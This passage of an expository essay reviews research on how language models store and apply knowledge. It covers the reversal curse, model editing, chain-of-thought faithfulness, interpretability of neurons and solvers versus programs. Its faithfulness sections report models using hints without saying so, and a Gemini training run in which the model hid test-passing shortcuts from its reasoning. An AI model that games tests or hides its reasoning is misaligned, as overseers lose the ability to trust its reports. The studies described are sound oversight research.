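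The main limitation is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and they found that questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents. They also left the attention weights and the later training in following instructions out of their analysis. Their results support the idea that models can learn general methods from examples, but only for a few kinds of elementary mathematics.

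### Practice with meaningless symbols

A more direct test is to teach a network procedures before training it on any facts. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms. In one exercise, the network had to predict the sorted version of a random list. In another, it had to predict what remained in a stack after a series of additions and removals. The researchers then trained the networks on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

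Small two-layer networks had to find one labelled item among 30. They were right about 10% of the time without practice, and 98% of the time after practice with simple sequences of balanced brackets. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within the most effective practice sequences, the benefit disappeared.

For larger networks, adding practice sequences equal to 0.1–0.3% of the training data was enough to beat ordinary training. Networks given this practice also predicted text as well as ordinarily trained ones while using only 55% of the usual data for English, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics. The largest network had only 1.3 billion weights, so it's uncertain how much a leading model would gain.

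Jiang and colleagues also copied only part of a practised network into a new one. Copying the attention weights helped most for code without comments, while copying the MLP weights worked better for English. The practice sequences contained no facts, so the benefit of copying the MLP weights would be hard to explain if MLPs only stored facts. Attention and MLPs therefore don't divide neatly into a store of procedures and a store of facts.

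A network could also combine skills learned by different networks. One such network started with attention weights from a network trained to remove duplicates and MLP weights from a network trained to apply a fixed rule to rows of ones and zeros. After further training on each of four tasks, it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 57.4% for networks without this earlier training. This modularity is limited, because a person can move a block of weights between networks and benefit from it but still can't read what the block contains or change one step of the method.

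### Defining a concept and applying it

Ryle's chess pupil could recite every maxim and still play stupidly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for the same gap between stating a rule and applying it in seven language models. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to define a concept, then recognise examples, write new ones, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the definition.

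The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the writing tasks and the same share of the editing tasks. When recognising examples, the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, compared with half for guessing (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then produced words that didn't rhyme, and recognised when asked that they didn't.

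Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually write one, so an examiner needs to ask only a few questions. A model may be able to define a haiku but not write one, so the same exam shows much less about what it can do. One objection is that the tasks might be hard for people too. The researchers answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these are weaker evidence than human scores on the same tasks would be.

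They also asked models to judge their own examples. On a scale from 0 (complete consistency) to 1 (random answers), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. So some models were already fairly consistent in 2025, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap between identifying a principle and applying it is narrower in reasoning models but hasn't closed. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) compared two small OpenAI models from 2025 on problems about competing businesses. For three of the problems, a grader recorded separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 of 27 answers and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, identified it in 10 and applied it correctly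 in 5.

Singh then told the models to state their principles and make predictions from them before deciding. GPT-5-mini identified the principle in 7 answers and applied it in 7. Singh concluded that the gap had closed, but the totals became equal partly because fewer answers identified the principle, and 4 of the 27 answers still showed a gap. With so few answers from only three problems, the experiment is better evidence that the gap still exists than of how large it usually is.

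### The reversal curse

An inference engine that has the fact "A is on B" can use it to find what A is on or what is on B. This is the simplest case of the declarative idea that a fact, once added, will serve every use. In 2023, researchers found that language models could fail even to use a fact in both directions.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training, known as fine-tuning, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model saw each fact in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. It then gave the right name for 96.7% of the questions that supplied the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of the questions that supplied the name. In a separate test with real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from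 the parent's name only 33% of the time.

The toy memory unit suggests a reason. It responds to "Tokyo" by making "Japan" more likely, but has no mechanism for the reverse. ACT-R's learned rule for the storeroom code had the same limitation.

Researchers have since found ways to train models in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. Another method hides words in a sentence and has the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions of this method with ordinary training. On invented facts about celebrities, models given ordinary training answered almost no reversed questions correctly, while those trained with the two versions answered 86.4% and 45.0% correctly. Both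 figures fell to zero if training never hid the item that the reversed question asked for.

Even the successful models didn't seem to store a fact once and use it in both directions. When Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the models' internal numbers, those for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if they were separate entries. The researchers looked only for linear relationships, so the two may be linked in a more complicated way. If there are two entries, correcting one may leave the other unchanged, which is the problem with duplicate copies that advocates of declarative knowledge wanted to avoid.

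The reversal curse is now much weaker in large commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. With a chain of thought, the difference shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing the answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because a model may have read a Wikipedia fact in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of their invented facts. The 2026 experiments with hidden words suggest that ordinary training still has the underlying problem, at least in the smaller models they used.

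### Correcting one fact

When a statement in a declarative system is wrong, someone can find and change it. Model editing is an attempt to do the same in a neural network by changing some of its weights without retraining it from scratch. One approach is to fine-tune the model on the new fact. Another, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), is to identify the MLP weights most responsible for the old fact and change those.

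Early tests of model editing showed success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from lenient tests. Suppose an edit should make a model say that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. A typical test would supply "Horacio" and then check whether the model predicted "Coppola", even if the model would have started with a different name. Tests also cut answers off at the length of the correct one, which hid later mistakes. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

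When models had to write complete answers without this help, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average in Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights. After 1,000 successive edits in each of three models, average success dropped to about 10%. Later edits disrupted earlier ones and damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models and methods may do better.

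Yang and colleagues tested only whether the model could give the new fact. A useful correction should also change what follows from that fact. If someone becomes a citizen of Japan, the answer to "Who is the head of state of this person's country?" should change too. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time, and they could already give 86–91% of the second facts, such as who leads Japan. But without a chain of thought, they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that combined the two. The unedited models correctly answered 51–54% of the same kind of question about their original facts, so editing made an existing weakness worse.

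Shi traced the failure to the model's middle layers, which need to represent "this person's country" as Japan in order to find Japan's head of state. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" at the end, but in those layers the phrase still mostly represented the old country. To check this, Shi took the numbers that the original model produced when it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence, and inserted them at the right point. In one model, this raised the success rate from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. The model could still do the second step, but the edit hadn't given it the right country to start from.

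Shi trained the edited model to represent "this person's country" in the same way that the original model represented "Japan". This raised success on the combined questions to 62–71%, higher than for the models' original facts, and the improvement also held in a model with 14 billion weights. The method reduced the side effects but didn't remove them. It preserved 46–66% of the correct answers about other people's citizenship and similar neighbouring facts, compared with 26–42% for ordinary fine-tuning. At least a third of those answers were therefore still lost, which would be unacceptable when correcting an entry in a database.

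Other recent methods have had smaller successes. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that an edit with ROME can come too late in the network for the layers that use it. Making the same edit in more than one place roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of at least 15.5 percentage points, but it also made the model's language less natural and affected more unrelated answers. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps. Its test is easier, because the editing method also receives the other changes in the chain, and the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one.

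When researchers edit a fact in a neural network, related facts still don't always change to match as of 2026, though the best new methods have reduced these failures. The evidence comes from fairly small models whose weights are public. Outside researchers can't edit the leading commercial models because the companies keep the weights private.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to leave the weights alone and put the fact in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Berglund and colleagues found that this removes the reversal curse, since a model that had just read "A is B" could easily work out "B is A". According to Coda-Forno and colleagues, models generally use information in the prompt more flexibly than information learned in training.

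Putting knowledge in the prompt restores much of what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. A person can add a sentence, read it later, correct it or delete it without knowing how the network works. Adding the sentence also doesn't change neighbouring facts in the weights. But the sentence still has to affect the model's behaviour at the right moment, which is a problem of control.

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would apply what they had learned earlier in a conversation without a reminder. In one task, the model learned a new operation, a Ω b = 2a + b², and had to use it correctly on the first attempt after 10 to 15 turns of distracting conversation. Other tasks tested whether the model would avoid a tool that had failed earlier, or whether the theme of one text would influence its later writing.

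The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% overall, and GPT-5 scored 63.0%. The overall score combines quite different abilities, such as being influenced by a theme and following a rule. The models did best on the tasks with explicit procedures. They were much worse at learning to hold back from an action (17.6%) than at learning to prefer one (75.0%). Most of the conversations were only about 500 tokens long, so the earlier text fit easily in the models' context, but they still often failed to act on it.

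## Do a language model's explanations describe what it computes?

When a doctor asked MYCIN to explain a conclusion, it displayed the rules it had used. A language model also gives reasons when asked, but it generates them as it generates all its text, by predicting one word after another. Those reasons are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes that computation.

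Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an unfaithful explanation of a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it gave the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the computation, they found two calculations running side by side:

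- A rough one combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and got "about 92".
- An exact one dealt only with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and neither calculation carries a 1.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it uses because it learned to explain and to add separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its method of adding because that method produced correct sums during training.

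The difference matters for predicting the model's mistakes. A poor estimate in the rough calculation could make an answer wrong by ten while leaving the last digit right. A forgotten carry would do the same, but only in sums that need one, whereas a poor estimate could also cause an error in 31 + 42, which needs no carry.

### How the researchers traced the sum

The difficulty with tracing a computation is that many of a network's neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs, seem to do several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by studying an imitation of the network that is easier to read. The method works roughly like this:

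1. Train a substitute for the MLPs, built from units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. (The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.)
2. Run a prompt through it, and add a correction wherever its results differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer, and discard the weak connections.
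4. Label the remaining features, and group those with similar meanings by hand.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and see whether the answer changes as expected.

The researchers labeled the features for addition by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 and checking which sums activated each feature. One feature was active whenever one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

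The last step is the most important, because a diagram of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model. For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram showed "Texas" as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It must have used the state to find the capital, though the diagram also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

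Researchers tested a language model's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 on a text that didn't look like arithmetic. The model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The original feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, so the model uses the same piece of arithmetic for different subjects.

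Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from this method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Nobody can interpret the corrections added in step 2. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show what the model did with the 6 and the 9 but not why it brought those two digits together. Even a successful diagram covers only one prompt and captures a small fraction of what the model is doing.

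### Hints that models use and don't mention

Tracing takes too much work to check thousands of explanations, so researchers often use a simpler test. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. They adjusted the scores for answers that would have changed by chance.

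Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both were trained to reason before answering. In a further experiment, a model received rewards for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These results are for models from early 2025, and no single percentage applies to every model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning. It cites a test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But the test used one exam and one kind of hint, which relied on models' tendency to agree with the user.

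It can also matter whether people read the chain of thought or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between the two in open-weight models. Other research, cited in *Lie to Me*, suggests that the chain of thought may be more faithful than the final answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem in ordinary test questions, without planted hints. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a different, plausible argument for each answer, at least one argument probably didn't determine the answer. Reasoning models again did better than others, but their explanations weren't entirely faithful.

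Researchers also alter a model's chain of thought by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting a mistake, then let the model finish. If the reasoning says that three tickets at £12 cost £36, they might change the total to £46. If the model then answers £46, it was relying on that line, but if it still answers £36, it either corrected the mistake or wasn't relying on the line.

A model can pass such tests and still be hard to supervise. *Lie to Me* mentions research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because reasoning that seems faithful may leave out important factors. For instance, a model's explanation of a loan decision might correctly include the applicant's income but omit the address, which also affected the decision.

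### Penalising what the model admits

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows the danger of penalising a model for writing about cheating. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, typically writing a program that passes its tests by returning the expected answers without doing the calculation. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

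Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Together, these figures suggest that the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, about 112 were silent. If the total then rose by 26%, as the signs suggest, about 459 out of 1,260 were silent at the end.

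In a comparable run after Google had stopped the training process from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This supports the view that the penalty had caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

MYCIN's designers could improve its explanations without affecting its diagnoses, because separate routines produced the two. A language model uses the same weights to produce its answers and its explanations, and training it to give explanations that look better can make them less accurate.

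### When models describe themselves correctly

There is also evidence that models can describe some of their own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. They trained one model to always choose the riskier gamble. When they later asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, reported, "The code I write is insecure."

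The new training examples contained no such descriptions, so neither model could have copied them from there. The models seem to have formed some internal summary of the behaviour that also affected what they wrote about themselves. But knowing that you take risks is different from knowing how you decide to take them. A person may accurately describe themselves as impatient without being able to explain why they snapped at somebody this morning. The models' self-knowledge was also patchy. Some had a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular trigger, and could sometimes report having it, but by default they couldn't name the trigger.

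Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a model's stated reason matched a step in its computation. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disorders and similar conditions. It had also represented those conditions as possibilities.

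The match between explanation and computation was less clear in another medical example. The model recommended asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain, and sensibly explained that this would help tell heart conditions apart. The researchers couldn't determine from the diagram whether the model had actually compared those conditions.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing the next word. For a longer calculation, it can write down an intermediate result and read it back. If it needs the number 4,176 to continue and can't recompute it within that limit, the number has to appear somewhere in the text.

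Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated this in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). The hints in the earlier experiments were so simple that a model could follow them without writing anything. METR used harder hints. When a model had to reason in writing to use a hint, its chain of thought almost always showed that it was using the hint.

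This is encouraging for people who want to catch a model planning something complicated, but it only helps if the model can't do the planning without writing it down. A stronger model may need no written steps for a calculation that takes a weaker one a page. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may leave out its motives or other things that influenced it. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a long problem than of why it chose one of two easy answers.

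### Reading the neurons

Faithful explanations would matter less if people could read the computation directly. For several years, most researchers thought a network's neurons were too confusing to read this way. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons puts unrelated concepts into the same neuron. This was why Lindsey and colleagues had to build a substitute model.

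In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

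The essay attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons gradually extending what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated functions.

The number of jobs this neuron has depends on how they are counted, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure changes with what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its figure is a rough guide.

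*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

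In research that was part of an Anthropic programme, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute several unrelated concepts, but only one at a time.

They also found that facts are spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. People may therefore be able to read a stored fact even if there is no single entry they could correct.

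A description of a neuron is useful only if it predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test fairly easy, since a description as vague as "something about American states" would often be enough. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

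Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested with only a 2.9% rise in the model's prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If each of those 286,000 neurons had a one-line description that took five seconds to read, a person would need almost 400 hours to read the descriptions for one token.

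XCON's engineers had a similar problem with their thousands of rules. But answering a particular question about a model doesn't require reading every active neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed a way to trace the neurons that matter for a given output without first training a substitute for the MLPs. They found that descriptions based on neurons were as compact as those based on one widely used type of learned feature.

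A machine could also do the translation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. This makes the activity much easier to read, but the sentences are themselves explanations, so somebody still has to check that they are faithful.

All these methods need checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can go wrong in the same way, and several produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation that attributes a learned concept to it must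 be wrong. Predicting the effect of switching off a neuron, then switching it off, tests a description of that neuron better than judging whether the description sounds sensible.

Most of the recent evidence about neurons comes from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' private models, though at least some probably would.

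People can already use neurons for some practical checks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than specially trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to have hidden the information without removing it, which someone who only questioned the model could easily have missed.

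## Should a language model write statements for a solver or programs to run?

People who can't rely on a language model's account of its reasoning can have it write something that another program carries out. The model can write a program that computes the answer, or it can write statements and leave a solver to find an answer that satisfies them. Comparing the two is probably the closest modern experiment on the declarative versus procedural question of the 1970s, because researchers can give one model the same problem twice and change only the form of what it writes.

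### One problem in two forms

Ana, Ben and Cara have £55 between them. Ben has £5 more than Ana, and Cara has twice as much as Ben. How much does Ana have?

For a solver, the model can turn each sentence into an equation, with a, b and c for the three amounts:

- a + b + c = 55
- b = a + 5
- c = 2 × b
- Find a.

The solver returns 10. A program could get the same answer like this:

1. Start with 55.
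2. Subtract 15.
3. Divide by 4.
4. Print the result.

Neither 15 nor 4 appears in the problem. To write this program, the model has to work out that the total is four times Ana's money plus £15. The £15 is Ben's extra £5 plus £10 for Cara, because doubling Ben's money also doubles his extra £5. If the model doesn't double that £5, it subtracts 10 instead of 15 and the program prints £11.25, which looks reasonable.

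*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of task into three jobs: translating the text into a formal description, planning the steps, and carrying them out. A model has to translate and plan to write a program, but it only has to translate to write equations.

In one comparison, an OpenAI model of the time solved 69.4% of problems that needed several equations at once when it wrote statements for a solver, and 43.4% when it wrote programs. On logic problems that needed five steps of deduction, the figures were 99.7% with a solver and 83.7% with programs. But on a general set of school mathematics problems, programs did slightly better, at 72.7% against 71.8%. Many school problems already give the steps in a convenient order, so a program can follow the text sentence by sentence and a solver has little planning left to do.

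### Where the errors come from

Suppose a model translates 90% of problems correctly into statements for an exact solver. About 90% of the answers will be right. Now suppose that when the model writes programs instead, it interprets 95% of the specifications correctly and codes 90% of those correctly. Then 85.5% of the answers will be right (0.95 × 0.90). The solver produces more right answers here, even though the model interprets more of the problems correctly when it writes programs. But if the model correctly coded 97% of the specifications it interpreted correctly, programs would produce more right answers, about 92%.

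The solver may also run out of time. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured this along with the other errors. They gave three models 100 kinds of scheduling, packing and similar problems, with 4,577 instances in all, and had each model write a solution in three ways:

- a complete search program in Python, a general programming language
- constraints written in Python and passed to a solver
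- constraints written in MiniZinc, a language designed for stating such problems, and passed to the same solver.

Each attempt had 256 seconds per instance. The table shows the share of all instances solved correctly and, in brackets, the share of returned answers that were correct.

| What the model wrote | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program in Python | 63.4% (81.2%) | 60.6% (85.6%) | 29.1% (60.9%) |
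| Constraints in Python | 70.2% (89.3%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 43.9% (83.9%) |
| Constraints in MiniZinc | 52.2% (92.4%) | 54.4% (92.5%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

Every model solved the most problems when it wrote constraints in Python. MiniZinc solved far fewer, but its answers were the most likely to be right. For every 1,000 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex returned 147 wrong answers with search programs, 84 with constraints in Python and 43 with MiniZinc. Someone who loses more from a wrong answer than from no answer might therefore choose MiniZinc.

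Both kinds of constraints went to the same solver, so the gap between them probably comes from how well the models write each language. The models have seen much more Python. Ye and colleagues had also written their logical statements in Python notation, partly for this reason. The most successful approach in 2026 was therefore to write declarative content in the notation of a procedural language.

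Training may narrow the gap. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) trains models to write logic puzzles as answer set programs, using a solver to sort their attempts into good and bad examples. The order of statements doesn't affect what these programs mean, so the solver can check a puzzle a few constraints at a time, which would be much harder with a half-written search program.

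Wang and colleagues also asked the models to make their solutions efficient. The typical solution ran hardly any faster, and DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate with constraints in Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. One common cause was that the model added a limit without proving it was valid. For example, a model might restrict the solver to routes under 100 miles when the best route is 110. In Kowalski's equation, "algorithm = logic + control", such a limit is meant to improve the control but changes the logic. Modern solvers already search well, so it is usually safer for the model to state the problem and leave the search to the solver.

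### Writing plans or describing the planning problem

For planning, researchers usually write statements in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL description gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal, along with what each action requires and changes. In words, an action for stacking blocks might be:

- **Action:** move X from Y to Z.
- **Requires:** X is on Y, and nothing is on X or Z.
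- **Result:** X is on Z and no longer on Y.

Unlike Winograd's PLANNER theorem for the same task, this contains no advice about the order of goals. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

A language model can write a plan itself, or it can write PDDL and leave the search to a planner. According to *PDDLCoder* (2026), dedicated planners still outperform language models that plan from PDDL descriptions. That conclusion comes from a review of earlier studies, so the newest models may have narrowed the gap. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared several models with the planner Fast Downward and found that two Gemini models sometimes failed because they reached their output limit before producing a plan.

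Descriptions can also get too long. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) argues that earlier tests overstated how robust writing PDDL is, because the problems were small and each fact in the text matched one fact in the description. A warehouse floor of 20 by 20 squares takes one sentence to describe in English, but the full description has 400 squares and 760 pairs of neighbouring squares. Models that had to write out every fact did worse on such problems. The paper instead had the model write a short program that generates the description. This scaled better in tests on four kinds of planning task, especially on large problems. A loop can list 760 pairs as reliably as ten, and the planner still gets a set of statements.

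Comparisons between the two approaches are rarely on equal terms. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that wrote plans directly with a method that wrote PDDL and passed it to Fast Downward. The paper warns that only the PDDL method had a planner to do the searching, so the results don't isolate how well the model wrote the PDDL. They also can't show that statements are a better form for the model's own reasoning, because the planner's programmers had already done much of the work.

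### A correct answer to the wrong problem

Suppose the model mistranslates "Ben has £5 more than Ana" as a = b + 5. The solver will return £17.50 for Ana, which is wrong for the original problem. A proof of that answer would still pass any check, because the answer follows from the equations the model wrote.

Wang and colleagues examined 750 answers that satisfied the constraints the model had written but did not solve the real problem. These came from the twelve problems that produced the most of them, and every one was a mistranslation. In 38%, the model had dropped a condition from a long description. In another 36%, it had misunderstood how to report the answer. In 16%, it had recognised a famous problem and written that one instead. For instance, it treated a shopper who needs certain goods at the lowest cost as a traveller who has to visit every market. The remaining 10% came from misreading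 special values, such as taking a zero in the data to mean that there was no road.

A solver catches some of these mistakes. If the statements contradict each other, it reports that there is no solution. If the model leaves out c = 2 × b, many values of a will fit, and the solver can report that the problem is ambiguous. Ye and colleagues used both signals to let their system decline to answer, whereas an ordinary program would only signal an error if it crashed. But neither signal catches a mistake like a = b + 5, because the problem still has exactly one solution. They also don't help with a school timetable, where people expect many solutions, so nothing looks wrong when the model omits the fact that one teacher doesn't work on Fridays.

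A separately written checker can test the answer itself. A program that checks a timetable for clashes is much easier to write than one that produces a timetable. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) tested plans similarly, against a correct PDDL description. Researchers have such a description because they prepared the test, but most users don't. If users ask the same model to write the checker, it may repeat its original mistake, such as leaving out a teacher.

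Another method is to get two independent translations and use the solver to find a case that fits one but not the other. For b = a + 5 and a = b + 5, it might return "Ana has £10 and Ben has £15". A person can then compare that case with the original sentence to see which translation is right. This works better with statements than with programs, because the solver can search every possible case for a difference. It fails if both translations contain the same mistake.

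### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant lets people use a model's reasoning without trusting the model. Someone states a theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Hewitt conceded this advantage of proofs in 1986. The model has to search for the proof as well as write it, but a mistake in either only wastes time, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof.

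Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. AI had generated the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

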